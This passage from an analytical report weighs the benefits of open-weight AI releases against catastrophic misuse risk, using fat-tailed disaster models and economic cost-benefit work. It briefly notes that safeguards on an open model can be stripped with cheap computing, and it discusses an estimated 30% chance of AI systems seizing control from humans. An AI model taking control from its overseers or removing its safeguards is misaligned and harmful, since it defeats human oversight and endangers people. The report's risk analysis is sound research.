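| 3 | 63% | 4% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 30% |
| 100 | 3% | 70% |

Even these figures give the record too much weight, because they are based on the assumption that the risk stays the same. For most of the three years, the available models were much weaker than the newest ones. The House chairmen report that in September 2026 an American developer tested the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, and found that it could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release five months earlier. The quiet years before September therefore provide very little evidence about how dangerous this model is.

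Failed attempts would be more informative, since they should be more common than disasters. Suppose there are 50 serious attempts for every successful attack and the authorities discover a fifth of them. They would then discover an average of 0.15 attempts a year if the yearly risk of a successful attack is 1.5%, and 0.03 if it is 0.3%. Three years without discovering an attempt would reduce the odds of the higher risk by about 30%, compared with about 4% for three years without a successful attack. But this requires a reliable way to recognise a serious attempt, and the cases that Anthropic reported in September show how difficult that is.

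### From monitoring to building American models

Faced with this thin evidence, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president, recommended in 2024 that the government monitor open-weight models and prepare for possible action. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* explains that it is hard to predict what open models will be able to do, and extremely hard to quantify their marginal risks and benefits. The agency wanted the government to track warning signs, such as the abilities of the best closed models, since open models would probably match them within months or years.

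That was a reasonable conclusion at the time, but monitoring helps only if there is time to act on the results. Organisations that advised the agency mostly put the delay between closed and open models at six months to a year and a half. Epoch AI's latest average is four months. If a government needs six months to assess a new closed model and agree on a response, comparable open models would now usually be out before it finished. The political basis for the review also changed in January 2025, when President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it.

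In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, again found the evidence mixed. It reported that more than half of commercially available foundation models had open weights. It considered cyberattacks and intimate images to be established kinds of misuse, but the risk of biological or chemical misuse to be uncertain because evidence was limited. It recommended assessing the marginal risk of each release while guarding against the ratchet problem.

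The House chairmen are more alarmed, but they do not propose ending open releases. Smalley (2026) lists some of their 12 recommendations in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open-weight models as an alternative.

American models could reduce dependence on China and the risk of hidden flaws, but they would not prevent misuse. The chairmen themselves point out that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The same would probably be true of an American model with similar abilities. An estimate of the proposal's effects should therefore treat misuse separately from dependence and hidden flaws.

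### How supporters and critics read the record

In July 2026, model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued in a public letter that open weights strengthen competition and help customers adapt models and avoid depending on a single supplier. The record supports much of this. Open models are cheaper, large companies have built products on them, and customers can run them without the developer's permission.

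Supporters can also point out that the recorded harms seldom depend on open weights alone. The attacker in South Korea also used closed models, and some financial firms had neglected basic security. Any American restriction would leave Chinese models in circulation, while American companies would lose access to a cheaper product. Supporters need to show only that a particular restriction would prevent too little harm to justify the losses it would cause, not that open models are harmless.

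Critics reply that the record is least informative about the harms that matter most. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety, and the calculation above supports their warning. Investigators usually learn which model an attacker used only if the attacker makes a mistake. Nobody can withdraw a release that turns out to be dangerous.

Nearly all the measured benefits come from ordinary work such as programming, answering customers and summarising documents, while critics worry mostly about hacking and biology. Airbnb's assistant, for example, can do its job without knowing how to build a cyberattack. If a developer could publish a model that handled ordinary work but lacked the dangerous skills, for instance by removing material from its training data, most of the savings measured so far would remain. The evidence for publishing such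 models is therefore much stronger than the evidence for publishing models with the dangerous skills.

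## How rare disasters dominate the average

No open-weight release has led to a known mass-casualty attack, so an analyst has to assume how deadly one would be. The biology forecasts estimate the probability of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, but such an epidemic could kill 150,000 people or 5 billion. Expected harm depends mostly on how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises across that range.

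### A power law with a cap

In a *fat-tailed distribution*, extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average. The usual example is the power law, which researchers also use for the value of discoveries:

P(X > x) = (x_m / x)^a

Here X is the number of deaths in a disaster, x_m is the smallest number that counts as a disaster, and a is the exponent. Disasters ten times as deadly are 10^a times as rare. If a is 1.5, they are about 32 times as rare and add a little under a third as much to the average. If a is 0.5, they are only about three times as rare and add about three times as much. As with discoveries, the average is then infinite unless something caps the number of deaths.

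The world's population provides a cap. If no disaster can kill more than H people, the average is

mean = x_m × a/(a − 1) × (1 − r^(a−1)) / (1 − r^a), where r = x_m / H

(When a is exactly 1, the mean is x_m × ln(H/x_m) / (1 − r).)

With a floor of 100,000 deaths and a cap of 8 billion, the average disaster kills about 299,000 people if the exponent is 1.5 and about 28 million, some 95 times as many, if it is 0.5. Both exponents are illustrative. The median death toll differs much less, at about 159,000 with the higher exponent and about 400,000 with the lower one.

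If AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of such an epidemic, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, it adds about 3,600 expected deaths a year with an exponent of 1.5 and about 340,000 with an exponent of 0.5. At the official US value of a statistical life, the added harm is $51 billion a year in the first case and $4.8 trillion in the second. The average of 2.5 million deaths used to make the biology estimates comparable corresponds to an exponent of about 0.85.

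The average also depends on how the analyst applies the cap. The formula leaves out every disaster that would exceed 8 billion deaths. If the analyst instead counts those disasters as killing everyone, the average doubles to about 56 million deaths for an exponent of 0.5 but hardly changes for an exponent of 1.5.

### Exponents from past disasters

Fat tails are common in nature. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, list hurricane damage, floods, landslides, wildfires and the sizes of asteroids near Earth as examples. The normal distribution that best fits US hurricane damage puts only 1% of storms above $31.1 billion, but three of the 71 storms up to 2017 exceeded that. Conte and Kelly also warn that the largest disaster on record is a poor guide to the next one. If damage follows a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5 and no cap, a disaster that breaks the record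 will on average be three times as large as the old record.

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus measured exponents for economic disasters, using output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The exponent was about 4.2 for falls of more than 15% over ten years and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. The lower exponent means a much fatter tail, but the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. These exponents describe lost income in single countries, so an analyst can't use them for deaths in a worldwide epidemic.

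The closest evidence for engineered pandemics is a set of guesses, which Shulman and Thornley cite in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. The median participant gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause human extinction. If a power law connects the two answers, its exponent is roughly 0.8, close to the 0.85 above. But a curve fitted to two guesses is weak evidence, and the guesses don't cover smaller epidemics.

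Exponents for terrorism and cyber losses need to be estimated separately from those for hurricanes, because attackers choose their targets and one flaw in widely used software can expose millions of computers at once.

Even a good record of past disasters leaves the exponent uncertain. The standard error of an estimated exponent is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of disasters. An estimate of 1 from ten disasters therefore has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 1.6, which includes both illustrative values.

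The choice of formula also adds uncertainty. A power law with an exponent of 0.85 has nearly the same average as Righetti's lognormal distribution for deaths, but the chance that an epidemic kills more than a billion people is about 1 in 3,000 with the power law and 1 in 2.5 million with the lognormal. Data on ordinary epidemics can't show which is right, because death tolls might follow one formula up to ten million and another beyond it.

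### How uncertainty fattens the tail

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that the exponent is 1.5 and a 10% chance that it is 0.5. The average disaster then kills 0.9 × 299,000 + 0.1 × 28.3 million people, or about 3.1 million. That is about ten times the average for an exponent of 1.5, and 91% of the total comes from the 10% chance that the exponent is 0.5.

The economist Martin Weitzman described the extreme case of this effect in what he called the "dismal theorem". His paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) is about global warming, but its argument applies to any disaster that could destroy nearly everything people have. The argument has five steps.

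1. *Put a value on consumption.* Set today's consumption at 1 and call future consumption C. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth C^(−η) to people who consume C, where η measures how much they dislike risk. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much after consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much after it falls by 99%. As consumption approaches zero, this value, the *marginal utility* of consumption, rises without limit.
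2. *Describe the future with a bell curve.* Let y be the natural logarithm of C, so that 0 means no change and −4.6 means a fall of 99%. Suppose y follows a normal distribution whose spread we know. Large falls are then so rare that the average value of an extra future dollar is finite.
3. *Admit that nobody knows the spread.* The analyst has to estimate it from a limited number of observations, and so averages over all the bell curves that might have produced them. Very wide curves get little weight, but far from the centre they supply nearly all the probability. The combined curve has a fat tail, in which the probability of a fall of size |y| shrinks only in proportion to 1/|y|^m. The power m grows with the amount of evidence.
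4. *Multiply the probability by the value.* At a fall of size |y|, an extra dollar is worth e^(η|y|). Suppose m is 10 and η is 2. Moving from y = −10 to y = −20 makes the outcome about 1,000 times less likely, but makes an extra dollar about 485 million times more valuable.
5. *Add up all the outcomes.* The product of probability and value keeps growing as the falls get larger, so the total is infinite. More evidence makes m larger, but exponential growth eventually overtakes any fixed power. The expected loss of welfare is infinite too if η is greater than 1.

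Read literally, the result implies that society should give up almost all its consumption today to make the future slightly safer. Weitzman avoided this conclusion by assuming a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation ends, which makes the total finite. He tied that minimum to a quantity resembling the value of a statistical life. This quantity, written here as λ, is the value that each person puts on avoiding the end of civilisation, as a multiple of one year's consumption. Estimates put the value of an ordinary statistical life at roughly 100 times yearly consumption. Weitzman thought that λ should be much higher, but nobody knows how much higher.

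If η is 2, the largest share of consumption that people in this model would give up to remove a probability p of the end of civilisation is

share = pλ / (1 + pλ)

At a probability of 0.5%, they would give up 33% if λ is 100 and 83% if λ is 1,000. The answer is now finite, but it depends heavily on λ, which no one can measure.

### Whether the infinity matters

Most of Weitzman's critics object to the first step, in which the value of a dollar rises without limit. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that might hit Earth, which we could deflect for $10 trillion. The usual formula implies that we should pay this however small the chance of a collision, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like that, and few people would think it should.

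Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, assumes instead that the value of an extra dollar stops rising once warming reaches some level. Expected losses are then finite, and a fat tail may not justify more spending than a thin one. Pindyck compares two distributions that both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. The chance of warming above 20°C is 1.7% with the fat-tailed distribution and 0.0045% with the thin-tailed one, but the thin-tailed distribution makes warming of 2°C or 3°C more likely. The expected benefit from prevention is higher with the thin-tailed distribution if the value of a dollar stops rising at any temperature up to nearly 10°C, and higher with the fat-tailed one if it stops rising at a much higher temperature.

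Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail does not always produce an infinite loss. If falls in consumption follow a power law with exponent k, the average value of an extra dollar is finite as long as η is less than 1 + k. If k is 3, which is within the range of the historical estimates, the average becomes infinite only if η is at least 4, which Nordhaus considers higher than people's normal aversion to risk. This result doesn't directly refute Weitzman, because his power law applies to the logarithm of consumption, which makes the tail for consumption itself much fatter.

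Another objection is that the theorem doesn't include policy choices. Nordhaus points out that the very worst outcomes make no difference to which policy is best if no available policy could prevent them. The same is true of an attack that would happen whether or not a developer released its model.

In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) argues that Weitzman's argument survives the objection about policy. If prevention makes extreme outcomes rarer without ruling them out, the expected loss can still be infinite. With a common formula for climate damage and one published distribution for warming, it is infinite when η is above 1.5. But Millner accepts the objection about the value of a dollar and shows that another standard formula keeps the losses finite. This leaves open how bad society should consider a catastrophe. Adding up individual preferences may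 not settle that, because a tiny number of extremely cautious people can determine the total.

Weitzman had replied to the main point before Pindyck and Millner made it. Nordhaus (2009) argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem's conditions hold only in limited cases. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) agreed that the infinity is easy to remove. An analyst can limit the value of a dollar, cut off the distribution or set a minimum level of consumption. But each fix replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where the analyst puts the limit. Weitzman called this sensitivity "an inconvenient truth to be lived with" and asked economists to publish results for many assumptions about extremes.

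Later work supports both sides. Conte and Kelly describe one study in which society would pay 10% of its consumption each year to prevent all warming if consumption could not fall below 0.5% of today's level. If it could fall to a ten-millionth of today's level, society would pay 99%. In another study, the amount stayed between 3% and 5% wherever the researchers set the maximum possible warming between 20°C and 50°C, because they assumed milder damage. Conte and Kelly also point out that a precise estimate may be unnecessary. In one widely used model, a carbon-free economy costs 7.4% of world output, so a willingness to pay 10% leads to the same decision as an infinite one.

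The critics are right that the infinity can be avoided, and this is even easier for AI misuse than for climate change. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so expected harm is finite if each life has a fixed value. But Weitzman is right that the answer depends on the tail. Even with deaths capped at 8 billion, the two illustrative exponents give estimates that differ 95-fold.

The fixed value per life is a strong assumption at that scale, because it puts the loss of everyone alive at about $114 quadrillion, or nearly 900 years of world output.

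Nordhaus's other reply was that people could change course if warming turned out worse than expected. Weitzman doubted there would be time, because about 35% of any carbon dioxide we emit is still in the air after a century. An AI developer can change course after an early attack if it hosts the model, but not if it has published the weights.

### Several catastrophes at once

These calculations treat one catastrophe as if it were the only one. Pindyck imagines 12 possible catastrophes, such as nuclear terrorism or an uncontrollable virus, and supposes that society would pay 10% of its output to avoid each one if the others did not exist. Society can't pay 120% of its output to avoid them all. Paying to avoid some makes people poorer, so they will pay less to avoid the next. The threat of other catastrophes has the opposite effect, because it makes people expect to be poorer and so raises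 the value of preventing a further loss. Pindyck expects the first effect to be larger unless there are only a few catastrophes.

Suppose, in Weitzman's model with λ set to 100, that three hypothetical and independent catastrophes each have a 0.5% chance of ending civilisation, and that preventing each one costs 25% of today's consumption. People would pay up to 33% to prevent any one of them if it were the only threat, so each project is worth its cost on its own, but preventing all three would cost more than people would be willing to pay.

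| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption left | Chance that civilisation survives | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.5% | 98.507 |
| One | 75% | 99.0% | 98.672 |
| Two | 50% | 99.5% | 98.505 |
| Three | 25% | 100% | 97.000 |

Society does best by preventing just one of the three disasters. Preventing two is slightly worse than doing nothing, and preventing all three is much worse, even though an analyst who looked at each project alone would have approved all of them.

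This effect matters only when prevention is very expensive. Withholding one model might cost society $50 billion a year, which is about 0.04% of world output and would barely reduce people's ability to pay for other precautions. An analyst can ignore the effect for a single release, but it could be large for a proposal to stop all advanced AI development for decades.

Preventing one catastrophe also makes it slightly more worthwhile to prevent another. Shulman and Thornley use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17%, slightly below the sum of 18% because more than one could happen. Removing the pandemic risk alone would improve the chance of avoiding all three by about 2.6 percentage points. If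 the other two risks were already gone, removing it would improve that chance by the full 3 points.

A more common mistake with AI is to compare each kind of harm separately with the gains, instead of adding up all the harms first. Suppose a release brings gains of $60 billion a year but adds $40 billion a year of expected harm from biological attacks and another $40 billion from cyberattacks. The gains exceed either harm on its own, but the harms total $80 billion, so society can expect a net loss of $20 billion a year.

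### What to report besides the average

Readers can't see the assumptions behind a single average. The simplest remedy is to publish the result for several caps and exponents, as the table does for the 1.2 percentage points of added yearly risk, with a floor of 100,000 deaths.

| Exponent | Added deaths per year, cap of 10 million | Cap of 1 billion | Cap of 8 billion | Share from the worst 1% of epidemics, cap of 8 billion |
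|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3,200 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 21% |
| 1.0 | 5,600 | 11,000 | 14,000 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 12,000 | 120,000 | 340,000 | 74% |

The table can also be used for a test that Nordhaus recommends, which is to include ever rarer events and check whether the answer stops changing. Nordhaus's example is a building code that first allows for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000 years, and so on. If the safe distance from the fault stops changing, planners can ignore anything rarer. With an exponent of 1.5, the result barely changes once the cap reaches 1 billion. With an exponent of 0.5, it nearly triples between caps of 1 billion and 8 billion, so the decision depends on whether an epidemic could kill almost everyone.

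Such a table represents the uncertainty faithfully but may not help anyone decide. Its largest figure is more than 100 times its smallest, so people on either side of an argument can quote the figure that suits them. The analyst can reduce this problem by giving each exponent a probability and explaining the choice. But as the 90–10 example showed, the estimate for the lowest exponent will then dominate the average even if its probability is small.

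The share of deaths that comes from the worst 1% of epidemics shows how much of an estimate rests on events that nobody has seen. Righetti's lognormal distribution and the power law with an exponent of 0.85, for example, have almost the same average, but the worst 1% of epidemics account for about 18% of the deaths in the first and 72% in the second. If the share is small, better data on ordinary epidemics will improve the estimate, but if it is large, researchers would learn more by studying what could stop an epidemic from spreading to everyone. The share depends on the same uncertain exponent as the average, though, and a large share is no reason to dismiss the estimate, because the danger may really lie in the extremes.

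Probability limits come in two forms. The first ignores any outcome below a certain probability. This prevents absurd conclusions such as the $10 trillion asteroid defence, and it stops an analysis from depending on scenarios that anyone could make up. Weitzman considers such thresholds arbitrary, and for fat-tailed harm they can discard most of the expected harm. With an exponent of 0.5, the added yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than a billion people is about 1 in 13,000. An analyst who ignored everything rarer than 1 in 10,000 would leave out those epidemics and, with them, 65% of the expected deaths. Developers could also stay below a threshold by dividing one large risk among many releases, as in the ratchet problem.

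The other form sets a maximum acceptable probability for a catastrophe, such as one chance in a million each year that a release causes a billion deaths. A regulator does not have to put a price on a billion lives and can apply the same limit to every developer. But the limit ignores benefits, so the same limit applies to a model that could cure several diseases and one that writes advertisements. Applying it also requires the probability that is hardest to estimate. In the example, the added risk is about 1 in 87 million a year with an exponent of 1.5, which is well within the limit, but 78 times the limit with an exponent of 0.5.

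A precautionary rule uses no probabilities. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has explored such rules for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Under the simplest version, the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule suits decisions about publishing weights better than most decisions, because publication is irreversible and the worst outcome could be extreme. It also protects against an analyst's overconfidence about the exponent.

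Applied strictly, though, the rule would forbid almost anything that could conceivably end in disaster. Weitzman himself worried that a precautionary principle taken too literally might "freeze all progress". The rule may also give no answer when every option could end in disaster. Withholding a biology model, for example, could leave the world without a vaccine when a natural pandemic arrives, so releasing it and withholding it could both end with millions of deaths. And the result is the same whether the worst outcome has a probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in a trillion.

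Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need special rules because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on prevention. They use Ord's estimates to calculate that the average US citizen has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade. Reducing that risk by a thousandth of its size, or one chance in 100,000, would be worth $142 per person at the official value of a life, which comes to about $48 billion for the whole country. Many precautions would be worth their cost even if the true risk were much lower than Ord thinks, so the conclusion does not depend on an accurate probability.

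That reasoning works well for cheap precautions such as better protective equipment. It works less well for withholding a valuable model, where the gains and the expected harm may be similar in size and the exponent can determine which is larger. Here the analyst should report the table, the share from the worst 1%, and the probability given to each exponent. A precautionary rule is easiest to defend as a tie-breaker when the result changes sign within the plausible range of exponents. It would then favour hosting a model over publishing its weights, since the developer could still publish them later.

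## Setting gains against catastrophe in one calculation

A few authors have weighed a technology's gains against its worst possible harm in a single calculation. Most study larger choices than whether to release one model, such as whether to develop advanced AI at all or to speed up science. An analyst can still use their methods for a smaller decision and learn from their results which assumptions need the most work.

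### Ten per cent growth and a chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year, five times the long-run US rate, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop using the AI at any point and keep the higher income, so the choice is how long to run it.

Running the AI for T years multiplies consumption per person by e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where g is 10% and δ is 1%. Expected welfare is proportional to

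e^(−δT) × u(c), with c = c₀e^(gT)

where u(c) is a person's wellbeing in a year with consumption c, and being dead counts as zero. One more year brings a gain of g × c × u′(c), because consumption grows by g and each extra dollar adds u′(c) to wellbeing. It also brings a probability δ of losing u(c). The AI is worth running as long as the gain is larger, which means

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, expressed in years of consumption. Jones puts it at 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. The right side is 10, so society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

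How long that takes depends on how quickly extra wealth adds less wellbeing as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. To get from 6 to 10, the logarithm of consumption has to rise by 4, so people have to become e⁴, or about 55, times richer. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

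Logarithmic utility corresponds to η = 1 in Weitzman's notation, and economists often assume that extra wealth loses value faster than that. If η is 2, Jones's formula for wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, with today's US consumption set at 1. Wellbeing is 6 today, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. People reach the stopping point after only 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer, and the total risk they accept falls to 4%. If η is 3, the total risk falls to 2%. If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, the right side of the condition is only 5, so society should not start the AI even with logarithmic utility.

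In a second version, the AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth to 10%. The table shows the highest one-time risk worth taking.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The middle row can be reproduced by adding up all future wellbeing at Jones's discount rate, which gives 325 units with normal growth, 342 with 10% growth and 350 with infinite wealth, only eight more. The gamble on 10% growth is worth taking if the chance of survival times 342 exceeds 325, so the risk must be below 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the total rises to 458 because people live much longer. Extra years of life do not lose value as people get richer, and Jones points out that they are "in the same units" as the risk of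 extinction.

When η is 1 or less, infinite wealth justifies any risk short of certain death, a result Jones finds unappealing. This is the dismal theorem in reverse, with an unlimited gain in place of an unlimited loss. Growiec and Prettner (2025) find a similar pattern in *The Economics of p(doom)*. A planner would often prefer not to develop AI that outperforms people at all valuable work if some risk of extinction is unavoidable. The conclusion reverses only if wellbeing can rise without limit.

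The high figures for longer lives assume that AI halves the death rate, which in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. That is far more than anyone has shown AI can do. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider extinction worse and would accept less risk.

The formula also fits rich countries better than poor ones. If η is 2, it implies that anyone consuming less than a seventh of the US level, or about $5,700 a year, has negative wellbeing, so many people alive today would be better off dead. Jones's broader point about inequality doesn't depend on this flaw. An extra thousand dollars is worth more to a poor person, so poor countries may be more willing to accept the risk. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* also reports Jones's warning that the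 entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

The shape of the utility curve hardly matters for a single capability. Under the condition above, a small permanent rise in consumption justifies a one-time extinction risk of up to one-sixth of the percentage increase, whatever the value of η. For example, a capability that made everyone permanently 0.1% richer would justify a risk of at most 1 in 6,000. The three values of η give different answers only when the gains are large enough to change how much people value additional money.

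### What safety is worth to people alive today

Jones's second paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), takes the development of AI for granted. It starts with a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time and assumes that safety spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, cutting the total from 1% to 0.75%.

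At $10 million, a life is worth about 180 years of average consumption. That drops to about 120 after discounting and allowing for the fewer years people will have left when the danger arrives. The avoidable half of the risk is 0.5%, so removing it is worth 0.5% × 120, or 60% of a year's consumption, to each person. If future generations are given no weight, the best policy in this baseline is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years to reduce the risk. Counting as many future people as are alive today raises the annual share to 29.5%.

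The weak point is how well the money works. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk and for the effect of spending. The average was 8.1% of GDP, but a third of the simulations recommended spending nothing. The first dollar is worth spending only if

ξ × T × WTP > 1

where ξ is the share of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years, and WTP is what people would pay to remove all the avoidable risk, as a share of GDP. In the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the danger or the effect of spending were five times smaller, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero.

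Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with ordinary government methods. They consider a package of precautions against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years:

1. They assume that the package cuts the chance of a catastrophe with at least 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
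3. At $7 million each, the lowest official value at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, it is worth $646 billion today at a discount rate of 7%.
5. Americans who are already alive would receive about 80% of this, or $517 billion.

The package passes the test even when only living Americans are counted, and it would still break even if it cut the risk by only 0.08 percentage points. But Shulman and Thornley have no measurement of how much it would reduce the risk. They ask readers to imagine 1,000 versions of the world and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one.

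They also explain the limits of this reasoning. Someone who gives overwhelming weight to future generations might accept almost any cost today for a tiny reduction in extinction risk. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject a policy based on that view, and they count missed cures among its costs.

### When faster science stops paying

Jones assumes a growth rate that no country at the technological frontier has sustained for long. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, starts instead from the past benefits of science. Clancy compares a world where science continues as normal with one where all science pauses for a year. The pause reduces income and health, but it also delays by a year the start of a "time of perils", when many more people can engineer dangerous viruses. The delay is useful because something else, such as advanced AI, might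 transform the world before the danger begins.

A year of science eventually makes everyone's income 0.25% higher and adds about 0.19 years to life expectancy. Clancy expects these gains to take 74 years on average, 20 years for a discovery to become a technology and another 54 for the technology to reach a typical person. By contrast, an engineered virus could spread around the world within months.

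Clancy illustrates the trade-off with a parent who cares equally about a child and a grandchild. If the perils begin a year earlier, the child faces an additional chance d of dying. The child's death would also mean that the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. The grandchild benefits from the year of science, with 0.125% more lifetime wellbeing from income and 0.261% more from health. The two sides are equal when

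d = (0.125% + 0.261%) / 2 ≈ 0.19%

In Clancy's two full models, the gains and harms balance if an additional 0.13% or 0.15% of the world's population dies each year, which is roughly 11 million or 12 million people. To judge whether the danger is that large, Clancy used a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and biosecurity experts debated such risks and revised their answers.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
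|---|---|---|
| Added yearly chance of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Added deaths worldwide per year | 170,000 | 3.1 million |
| Yearly chance of extinction | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better, in years of today's world welfare | 19,000 to 91,000 | 95 to 470 |

Both groups' estimates of added deaths are well below the break-even value, so the benefits of science exceed the harm if humanity doesn't go extinct. The possibility of extinction changes this, as the last row shows. In Clancy's more realistic model, a year of science is worth about 3% of a year of the world's present welfare, or 11 days of life for everyone. A 1-in-4,375 chance of losing a future worth more than about a century of present welfare would outweigh that.

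The choice of forecasters therefore greatly affects the result, because their estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of about 140. Clancy thinks there is a 75% chance that the superforecasters are right. Participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower risks. Those most worried about AI also gave higher chances of disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests that they are pessimistic in general. However, forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study expected AI to match virologists years later than it did.

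Clancy puts the chance that faster science is not worth its extinction risk at only about 6%. But as Clancy acknowledges, an unlikely scenario can still dominate the average. If there is a 6% chance that the experts' figure is right, and the superforecasters' figure is right otherwise, the average yearly chance of extinction is about 1 in 64,000, nearly ten times the superforecasters' estimate. A pause would then be better if the future were worth more than roughly 2,000 years of today's welfare.

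Readers of Clancy's online summary, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, objected to discounting the distant future at a constant rate. One argued that even 1% a year gives practically no weight to a civilisation 10,000 years away, and that if people spread through space, the value of the future could easily exceed the superforecasters' threshold. Others replied that nobody can predict what today's decisions will do over such periods. A pause is better at any discount rate below about 1.4% under the experts' risk estimates, but only below about 0.05% under the superforecasters'.

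Clancy also considers that it may be too late for a pause to help, because scientists may already have published the dangerous knowledge and AI may soon make it usable. Faster science would then do no extra harm. But the same possibility counts against unlocking a biology model, because access to the model would let people use that knowledge sooner.

### Open weights and biological weapons

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considers a choice much closer to unlocking. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Greenblatt estimates that publishing the weights of models with this ability would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with a world where only closed models with good safeguards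 have it.

Greenblatt's estimate is a rough judgement. Greenblatt thinks COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and that open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A 0.1-point increase gives 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the rest of the estimate must come from a larger increase or from the small chance of a much worse pandemic. Righetti's main estimate for lone attackers is 12,000 deaths. One reader calculated that epidemics since 1900 have killed an average yearly share of humanity equal to about 2.4 million people today, so Greenblatt's estimate would add about 4%.

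At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To break even, open weights would have to raise GDP by about 0.1% to 1% more than hosted access to the same model would. Greenblatt doubts that they do. The savings Nagle and Yue measured support this doubt. Even scaled up for the recent growth of open models, those savings come to at most a few billion dollars a year. That figure leaves out many uses, but those uses would have to be worth at least 20 times as much to reach $100 billion.

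Greenblatt nevertheless thinks publishing the weights is probably beneficial overall, because it may reduce the larger risk of an AI takeover. The post estimates that there is a roughly 30% chance that AI systems will take control from humans, and that AI will kill perhaps 20% of people on average. Open weights let researchers outside the companies retrain models and study their internal workings, and may make the public more aware of what AI can do. If this makes a takeover less likely, it could save more people than the attacks would kill.

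If AI is expected to kill 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people, open weights would offset 100,000 deaths by reducing that expected toll by just one part in 16,000. If AI is expected to kill only 1% of people, open weights would have to reduce the toll by one part in 820.

But nobody has measured an effect that small, or even established its direction. Greenblatt accepts that open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which could bring a takeover closer. If open weights increased the danger by one part in 16,000, the expected deaths would double instead of disappearing. The argument therefore depends on openness helping safety research more than it helps the race for better models. Greenblatt judges that it does, but does not try to justify this fully.

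Researchers could get most of the benefit in less dangerous ways. Greenblatt agrees that the case for open weights would be much weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Developers could also remove virology data before publishing a model, which Greenblatt guesses would cut the biological risk to a half or a third of its level. Neither research on how a model represents its goals nor the ordinary work companies do with open models requires a model with virology skills.

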